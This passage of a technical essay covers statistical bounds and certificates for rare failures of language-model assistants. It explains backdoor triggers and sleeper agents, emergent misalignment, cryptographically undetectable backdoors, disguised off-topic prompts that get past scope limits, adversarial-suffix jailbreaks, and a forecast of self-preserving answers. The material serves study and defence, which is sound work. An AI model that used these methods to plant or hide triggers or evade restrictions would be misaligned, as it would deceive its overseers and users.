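The bound so far assumes that the experts catch every misleading reply. If they catch only a share $s$ of them, a clean test bounds $s \cdot p$ instead of the failure rate $p$, and the bound on $p$ becomes $3/(ns)$. With $n = 3{,}000$ conversations and $s = 60\%$, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. If the experts always miss one kind of failure, the test gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

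Graders also flag acceptable replies. If $f$ is the share of acceptable replies that the grader flags, the overall share it flags is

$$s\,p + f(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.8$, $f = 0.01$ and $p = 0.001$, the grader flags about 32 of 3,000 conversations, of which two or three are misleading. An employee can reread those 32, but the missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 2,968 that passed. The shop can estimate $s$ by planting misleading replies in the test, if the planted replies resemble the assistant's real mistakes.

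A judge's false alarms matter more when each request is sampled many times. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests after 10,000 samples of each, even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues, who list judges' errors as a limitation, found that this share was only 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. Their judge must therefore have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 harmless replies, at least from Olmo, but false alarms could still account for some of the rarest failures.

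Even a perfectly consistent grader needs a threshold for what counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues' judge gave scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. A lower threshold would have produced a higher failure rate for the same model, so a reported rate means little without the scoring rule.

### Certificates for the judge

A team can test a judge model on examples that people have labelled. If it has few of them, it may want to train the judge on them too, but a judge usually does better on its training examples than on new ones. PAC-Bayes bounds account for this by adding a penalty for complexity, which Lamb and colleagues measure as the number of bits, $K$, needed to describe how training changed the judge.

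The method works because short descriptions are few. We can give each possible judge a share $2^{-K}$ of the 5% chance of error that a 95% bound allows. The bounds then hold for all possible judges at once, including the one that training happens to pick. In a simplified version, looser than the one Lamb and colleagues use, the judge's error rate $R$ on new examples satisfies

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

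where $\hat{R}$ is its error rate on the $n$ training examples. For Llama Guard 3 8B, Lamb and colleagues reduced the description to as little as 80 bits, by training very few numbers and rounding them coarsely. The penalty is then about 19 percentage points with 792 examples and one point with 300,000.

On Egida, a set of 792 jailbreak attempts, the best certificates for five judges gave upper limits of 36% to 40% on the error rate. On BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 examples, the limits were lower, at 17% to 23%. Judges trained with standard LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, made fewer mistakes on new examples, but describing the changes to the model took up to 28 million bits, so the bound was a useless 100%.

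This kind of certificate requires a base model chosen without reference to the labelled examples, and examples drawn independently from the same prompts and generator that the judge will face. If the prompts or generator change, recomputing the bound requires a new labelled sample. A developer with enough data could instead hold some back and test the judge on it. When Lamb and colleagues tried this, it gave a tighter bound than the certificate once they held back about 10% of the examples on the two smallest datasets, and 1% on a third.

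We can combine a judge's certificate with a test of the assistant. Every misleading reply is either flagged by the judge or one of the judge's errors, so

$$\text{failure rate} \le \text{rate of flags} + \text{judge's error rate}$$

With a certificate of 17%, a test with no flags shows only that the assistant's failure rate is at most about 17%. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the judge's own error rate would have to be below 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that on held-out data takes about 3,000 human labels with no mistake by the judge, and those labels would bound the assistant's failure rate without the judge. Planting known failures to measure $s$ takes less effort and can make an imperfect judge useful.

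### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts every clean conversation the same, even though one message may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a misleading reply and another a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these chances, called elicitation probabilities, to predict failures too rare to appear in the test itself.

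Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one input in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It is a natural forecast for the worst of $n$ inputs. A test with 1,000 inputs can estimate $Q_p(100)$ directly but not $Q_p(1{,}000{,}000)$, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate in four steps:

1. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit, so an extrapolated score never corresponds to a probability above 1.
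2. They take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share $S(\psi)$ of inputs that score higher.
3. They fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, with $a$ negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions.
4. They set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score, which gives $Q_\psi(n) = -(\log n + b)/a$. Converting back gives $Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

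The line implies that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q_p(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose that one in 100 of the shop's test messages has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log Q_p(n)$ falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Four more tenfold increases bring $n$ to 10 million messages and $-\log Q_p(n)$ to 0.79, or a probability of 16%. The shop should expect its worst message of the year to get a misleading reply about one time in six, although 1,000 test conversations would probably all have been clean.

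For a total over all $n$ messages, Jones and colleagues use

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(u_i)\bigr)$$

which is the earlier formula $1-(1-p)^n$ with a separate probability for each message. This total can be high even when no single message is likely to cause a failure.

The method was tested on model-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 requests, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

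In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Jones and colleagues then forecast how likely the model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst prompt. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but much smaller than the probability of any harmful reply. In all of the tests, Jones and colleagues assumed that test inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution, and they did not study adversaries who adapt to the model.

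### Measuring small elicitation probabilities

Estimating an elicitation probability of one in a million by plain sampling takes millions of replies to a single message. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample $k$ replies $x_i$ from this altered model, and compute

$$\hat{p}(u) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i \mid u)}{P'(x_i \mid u)}\,h(x_i)$$

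where $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities of the reply in the original and altered models, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the altered model is a thousand times more likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another method of this kind and suggests using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

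### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was easy because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split could put paraphrases of the same request in both.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on prompts from real users that a dataset had marked as toxic. Each prompt's score was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest score among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

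A failure rate forecast from a test's few highest scores can be wrong for several reasons. Chance variation in those scores adds noise, which tends to make the forecast too high under the usual fitting method. If the true curve bends away from the fitted line, the forecast can be too high or too low. And if later inputs include a dangerous kind too rare to appear in the test, the forecast will be too low. Jones and colleagues may have seen fewer underestimates because this last problem arose less often in their data, where a model wrote all the requests for a given substance from similar instructions, whereas real users are more varied.

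To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its highest scores follow a straight line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecasts' squared error to about a third. They warn that training against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, for example by moving the failure to later in the reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

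A developer could instead search for dangerous inputs, but finding one doesn't show how often customers will write it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate the total probability of such inputs under an explicit distribution of prompts, without access to the model's weights. For the shop, that distribution would have to include the unusual phrases its customers use. A test with 1,000 messages will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million phrase like the one that triggered a payout in the earlier example, and the scores of the other messages may not indicate that it exists.

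## Failures confined to particular inputs

We can't tell from an average failure rate which customers an assistant fails, as the earlier example of the odd phrase showed. Suppose the shop now compares two assistants that each mislead customers about their rights in 0.01% of conversations. The first does so at random. The second misleads every customer who mentions "ex-display" goods, which happens in one conversation in 10,000, and no other customers.

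In a test of 3,000 random conversations, each assistant has a 26% chance of failing at least once, so the result doesn't distinguish them. If the shop finds a failure, it should rerun that conversation, perhaps 20 times. The second assistant will fail every time, and the first will almost certainly not fail again.

The two assistants need different remedies. The shop could sample three replies to each message and use the majority answer about the customer's rights. If the first assistant's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three replies are misleading is about 3 in 100 million. The second assistant would still mislead buyers of ex-display goods, because all three replies would be wrong. A clearance sale could also raise mentions of "ex-display" to one conversation in 100, which would increase the second assistant's failure rate to 1% while the first assistant's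 stayed at 0.01%.

A customer trying to get a false promise of a refund in writing would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success with the first assistant, but only one with the second if they know the phrase.

### Behaviour behind a trigger

A model has a backdoor if a hidden trigger in the input switches it to behaviour that its owner did not ask for. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but it also learns to agree with the user in training examples where the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". After training, it still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as a clean model would, but it agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion when the question begins with the trigger phrase.

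The phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a tester guessing at random would face about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible sequences. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained larger models with backdoors of this kind and called them sleeper agents. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to find.

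Inspecting a model's internal activations doesn't always reveal a trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its initial training. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the activations, still labelled the text as English through the middle and later layers, so a defence that looked for signs of French there would have missed the switch.

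Khilar had more success with the weights. The method compares a suspect model with the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, and ranks every token by how strongly the changes act on it. It uses a few clean fine-tuned models to estimate how much change is normal. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But the method failed when Khilar played an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to keep the measured effect low, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

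### Triggers that nobody planted

Training can also produce a trigger by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may also give harmful or hateful answers about unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with many good ones.

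Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, on data that was partly insecure code. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even with as much as 90% insecure code in the training data. For models trained on 20% insecure code, adding a system prompt that only asked for the answer as a Python string raised the rates to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1.

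In another experiment, the harmful examples were all fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o trained on a mixture in which these recipes made up 20% of the examples gave no bad answers to the standard questions. But when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were bad. The model had learned to connect bad behaviour with the sea, although no training example contained bad advice about boredom.

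Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation reduced but did not eliminate bad answers from a GPT-4o model that had first learned to write insecure code. The model then gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. With the coding-style system prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and the bad answers were concentrated on two of the eight questions.

An intervention can lower the failure rate on one kind of input and raise it on another. Developers sometimes use an inoculation prompt, an instruction added to bad training examples so that the behaviour looks requested. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on examples that teach GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler whenever a question asks for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler's name in 31% of replies to a question that asked for that format. With no system prompt, most of the inoculated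 models did so in 1% of replies or fewer. The rate was close to 100% when the system prompt repeated the inoculation instruction, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character. Some models also gave the name often when the system prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character.

These models were deliberately trained on bad data, and a commercial model may contain nothing similar. But the shop can't rule it out from tests that its supplier ran without the shop's system prompt, because the system prompt may itself be the trigger. (A test can also be a trigger, if the model recognises it as one.)

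### Assistants with a narrow purpose

A system prompt often limits an assistant to one job, such as booking medical appointments. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep to such limits. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each listing what the assistant should and should not answer. For off-topic questions, they took 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. Another model then rewrote each one to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping its content. For example, a question about fractions became a request to classify a customer's transaction for an audit.

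The table shows results in English for six models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
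| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

A test with only plain off-topic questions would have put Qwen-3's failure rate at 0.7%. The model answers 71% of disguised ones, but if one off-topic question in a hundred were disguised, the overall failure rate would still be only about 1.4%. Anyone who learns to disguise questions would get answers far more often than that overall rate suggests.

The 21 assistants may also differ in ways that the averages don't show. In a separate experiment with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions. If that figure is comparable with the 4.2% average, the other twenty assistants built on the same model refused about 1% on average.

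That experiment also showed that attempts within one conversation are not independent. Lei and colleagues gave each model a disguised question that it was known to answer before asking another question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for disguised questions and from nearly 100% to 53% for plain ones, but Gemma-3 27B refused plain questions about as often as before. The first answer becomes part of the input for the next one, so a customer who succeeds once may find the second attempt much easier.

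Adding a reminder after the user's message to focus on the system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions to 85% and barely affected its ordinary work. The same reminder halved the share of legitimate questions that Gemma-3 27B accepted, from 74% to 37%. Lei and colleagues also found a further rewording that led ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a forbidden coding question, so the best models' high scores do not show that they refuse every disguised question.

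Most of the off-topic questions were harmless, so the shop would lose little if the assistant answered them. Lei and colleagues treat such an answer as a sign that the assistant's other limits may also fail. This is plausible, but they did not test whether a model that answers a question about fractions is also more likely to mislead a customer.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better testing can miss failures planted by a dishonest person who trained the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on a random sample of past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last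 digits of the amount.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. The dishonest company treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. It adds a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output. Otherwise, the original classifier does.

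A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. If a signature were 256 bits long and only one value fitted each message, a random guess would succeed with probability $2^{-256}$. More computing time would not help much, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient tester can tell from the original by trying inputs. Even someone who has seen many altered applications cannot produce a new one.

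An expert who read the classifier's code might still notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor from an expert who has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple networks. One of these adds up many cosines of the input and bases its decision on the sign of the total:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)\right)$$

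Honest training draws the numbers in $g_i$ at random and then learns the weights $w_i$. The dishonest company draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total changes sign as well, and so does the decision. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve the hardest cases of these problems. (This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, since anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key.)

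The theorem concerns a trainer who plants the backdoor on purpose, and it gives no reason to think that honest training produces undetectable triggers. The second construction uses networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether it would survive the further training that networks usually receive. Khilar lists later results that extend undetectability to larger image models and some deep networks, but in every result the attacker constructs the weights.

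An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels on such examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary. If training on these examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. An attacker can't install a trigger condition this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

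Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models told new triggers from ordinary inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than chance. The result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an incident, but a shop testing a new assistant has no such examples.

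If the shop can't rule out a backdoor, it can still limit the damage. A trigger could make the assistant request an unapproved refund of $5,000, but `payOut` would still reject it. Property B has no such protection, so the shop must trust whoever trained the model or rely on a judge unaffected by the same trigger.

### From an average to every customer

Even with an honest supplier, the shop might want a per-input guarantee for property B, which would limit the chance of failure for each customer. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) study a closely related statistical problem in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Conformal prediction can make such ranges correct for 95% of patients without assuming anything about how patients' characteristics relate to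 their results. The method needs only past patients who are comparable with future ones. But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients.

A guarantee of 95% for each patient is much harder. If patients can differ in infinitely many ways, the doctor's records almost never include anyone exactly like the next patient. Without assuming that similar patients respond similarly, the doctor can't use the records to rule out a quite different response from this patient. Earlier work had shown that any method with such a guarantee for all possible populations must give ranges of infinite average length, which are as useless as a guard that blocks everything.

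Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker promise would be achievable. Suppose the doctor wants the ranges to be wrong for at most a share $\alpha$ of any group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all patients. There is an easy way to achieve this. If the error rate in a group is $r$, the group adds at least $\delta r$ to the overall error rate. An overall rate of at most $\alpha\delta$ therefore implies

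$$\delta r \le \alpha\delta, \quad\text{so}\quad r \le \alpha$$

To be right for 95% of every group that includes at least a tenth of the patients, the doctor needs ranges that are right for 99.5% of patients overall, and these may be very wide. The main theorem is that any method that guarantees 95% for all such groups, in all populations, must give ranges about as wide, on average, as this simple method does. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions similar results for methods that estimate a patient's average or median outcome.

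The theorem assumes that no single input has a positive probability, which isn't strictly true of text. A customer can type only finitely many messages of a given length, and some, such as "where is my order", come up every day. But most longer messages occur only once, so the shop has the same practical problem as the doctor. Assuming that similar messages fail at similar rates would be a risky way around this, because the failure rates that Angell and colleagues estimated varied enormously between paraphrases of the same request.

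The shop needs far fewer tests if it names the groups in advance. To show that the failure rate is at most 1% in every possible group that makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations, it would have to show an overall failure rate of at most one in a million, which takes 3 million clean tests by the rule of three. To show the same for buyers of ex-display goods alone, it needs 300 clean conversations with such buyers, but someone has to think of that group before the test. Barber and colleagues prove more generally that useful guarantees are possible if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

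### Withholding doubtful outputs

A developer can also keep an average low by holding back the outputs most likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) show in *Conformal Risk Control* how to choose the threshold for holding back outputs so that there is a guarantee on the average. Suppose a judge model scores each of the shop's replies, and the scaffold sends only those that score at least $\lambda$, leaving the rest to an employee. The loss for a conversation is 1 if the scaffold sends a misleading reply and 0 otherwise, so raising $\lambda$ can never increase the loss.

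The shop takes $n$ past conversations that experts have graded and computes the average loss $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ for each threshold. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and $B$ is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 3,000 conversations and a target of 0.1%, the shop can use the lowest threshold at which the scaffold would have sent at most two misleading replies. The chance that the next conversation ends with a misleading reply is then at most 0.1%.

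The extra term $B/(n+1)$ comes from assuming that the next conversation will fail. If the shop could see that conversation, it could add it to the other 3,000 and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss over all 3,001 within the target. If past and future conversations are of the same kind, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 3,001, so its expected loss under that threshold would be at most 0.1%. The shop hasn't seen the next conversation, but by assuming the worst about it, the shop always picks a threshold at least as strict, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

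The proof doesn't depend on how good the judge is. A poor judge only makes the shop withhold more replies. But the guarantee is an average over customers. The assistant that misleads every buyer of ex-display goods has an overall failure rate of 0.01%, so it meets a target of 0.1% even if the shop withholds nothing.

### The minimum share withheld

The loss in this example treats a withheld reply as a success. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, sets a stricter target, an average loss of at most $\alpha$ among the outputs the system releases. How much the system must withhold to meet this target depends on the average loss $\mu$ before anything is withheld and the largest possible loss $M$.

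Let $p$ be the share of outputs released. The released outputs contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the overall average, and the withheld ones at most $M(1-p)$. Together they make up the whole of $\mu$, so

$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p)$$

Rearranging gives $p \le (M-\mu)/(M-\alpha)$, and the share withheld is therefore

$$1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

Kotte gives the example of a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names of people, places and organisations in news text, with an average loss of 0.24. If the largest possible loss is 1, reducing the average to 0.10 requires withholding at least $0.14/0.90$, or 15.6%, of outputs. For 1,000 outputs with a total loss of 240, that is at least 156. If all 156 were completely wrong, the other 844 would have a total loss of 84, an average of just under 0.10.

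The system can reach this minimum only if its score ranks the worst outputs last and enough outputs are completely wrong. If the score carried no information, the released outputs would be as bad as the withheld ones, and the system could meet its target only by withholding everything. For a shop whose assistant misleads 0.5% of customers, a target of 0.1% would mean withholding at least 0.4% of replies, or about 40,000 conversations a year, even with a perfect judge.

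Kotte tried the approach on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The six open models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks included answering questions and extracting data. The best of three statistical methods could certify a threshold in only 80 cases (11%). The loss on fresh data from the same dataset did not exceed the target in any of those cases. On the harder tasks, the models were usually wrong too often for a strict target to be practical. On one set of questions, the average loss was 0.80, so a target of 0.10 would have meant withholding at least 78% of the answers.

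Self-consistency, which measures how often a model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, was the most useful confidence score overall. It works for the assistant that fails at random, because a misleading reply would disagree with most of the others. But the assistant that always misleads buyers of ex-display goods would receive a high score, because it would give them the same wrong answer every time.

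The certificates also depended on the data staying the same. In 16 cases, Kotte chose a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another with a target of 0.10, and 14 missed the target. A method that kept adjusting the threshold as errors were found also missed it in 14 cases. The average loss on the new datasets was between 0.40 and 0.84, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs to meet the target.

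A third method, which releases an output only while the evidence so far supports the target, met the target in all 16 cases. On easier data it still released 65% to 97% of outputs. But it requires feedback on whether each output was correct, including those it withheld, so the shop would have to grade every conversation.

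## Certified robustness: what the certificates cover

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's behaviour stays within a stated bound for every input in a named set, including untested inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker. Rate guarantees and conformal thresholds, by contrast, hold only while customers keep writing the kind of message that the shop tested. A certificate is in effect a universal or per-input guarantee with the permitted inputs $U$ narrowed to a set that a proof can handle.

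Researchers developed these certificates for image classifiers because a change too small to see can make a classifier mislabel a photograph. Defences that stopped known attacks kept failing against new ones, so researchers tried to prove that no small change could alter the classifier's label.

### Bounds carried through the network

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a range for each value in a network. Suppose the brightness $x$ of a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One layer computes $a = 2x$ and $b = x$, and the next computes $c = a - b$. Then $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so $c$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This range is sound, because it contains every value that $c$ can take. But $c$ always equals $x$, so the range is three times too wide. This happens because the calculation treats $a$ and $b$ as if they could vary independently, although both come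 from the same pixel.

If the network answers "cat" whenever $c$ is above 0.3, the method can't certify this image, even though no permitted change would alter the answer. A type checker rejects some harmless programs for a similar reason. In a deep network, the excess width can grow with each layer.

A tighter method bounds each intermediate value with linear functions of the original input, which gets this example exactly right because $2x - x = x$. It loses accuracy wherever the network computes a nonlinear function. Language models are transformers, networks whose "attention" layers mix information from different tokens using softmax weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that these layers combine two matrix multiplications with a softmax, and describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

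*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to the softmax. Given a range for each attention score, it computes exactly the smallest weighted average that the layer could produce, which a verifier needs to know. This minimum occurs when every value below the average has its highest possible score and every value above it has its lowest, so after sorting the $K$ values, a program needs to try only $K+1$ combinations. No sound method that uses only these ranges can give a tighter bound. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) attributes the looseness of bound propagation to treating one operation at a time. Its certificates were tighter than those of two standard methods on every attention head tested, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

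Computation is a separate obstacle. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that larger models need more time and memory, because the bounds have to pass through every layer, and also need further approximations. For a language model, even a tight bound on one pass through the network would cover only the probabilities of the next token, not a whole sampled reply.

### Randomized smoothing

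*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$, without examining the network's internals. Given an image $x$, $g$ makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs $f$ on them and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against, so it masks them.

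Suppose $f$ gives answer A on noisy copies of an image $x$ with probability $p_A$, and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$. An attacker shifts the image by a distance $d$. How far $p_A$ falls depends on which noisy copies get the answer A, and since we know nothing else about $f$, we assume the worst. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, $p_A$ falls the most when $f$ answers A for everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the image moves towards that boundary.

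Measured along the direction of the shift, the noise is a single bell curve centred on zero. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The boundary must lie at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ for A to have probability $p_A$. The attack moves the centre of the curve from 0 to $d$, which lowers the probability of A to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

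By the same argument, the probability of a rival answer rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. Answer A stays ahead as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma$ is greater than $\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma$, which means that $d$ must be less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so $R = 0.25 \times 4.652$, or about 1.16. $g$ gives the same answer for every image within that distance of $x$. Like the argument for $\mathrm{Comp}'$, the proof holds for any $f$, however large. Cohen and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

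The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel from black to white, or 100 pixels by about 0.1 each. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best smoothed classifiers were both correct and certified for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

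Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so $g$ has to estimate it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three puts $p_A$ at 0.997 or more with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 for $\sigma = 0.5$. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius is about 2.0, which is less than 50% larger for 100 times as much computation. The certificate covers every attack within the radius, but there is a small chance that the samples were misleading.

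A certified answer can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image with probability 0.75, which is certified on every image but useless. They also point out that an attacked image can be certified. If someone has altered a photograph enough to change the classifier's answer, the defender sees only the altered version, and the certificate may guarantee that small changes to it won't change the wrong answer.

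### Why text needs a different notion of nearness

A small distance between two images usually means they show the same thing, but a small change to text can reverse its meaning. If a customer writes "the kettle is not working" instead of "the kettle is working", the message is only four characters longer, counting the space, but the right answer is completely different. A certificate that forced the assistant to treat these two messages alike would do harm. Two messages can also mean the same thing without sharing any words.

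Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, observe that someone trying to get past a chatbot's safety training doesn't need to hide the attempt from a human reader. The attacks they study add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. In earlier work they cite, adding 20 such tokens to the end of harmful requests made GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fail to recognise 84% of them as harmful.

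### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' defence relies on the attacker only adding text. It uses a filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. For example, to protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end, the defence runs the filter on the prompt as received, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

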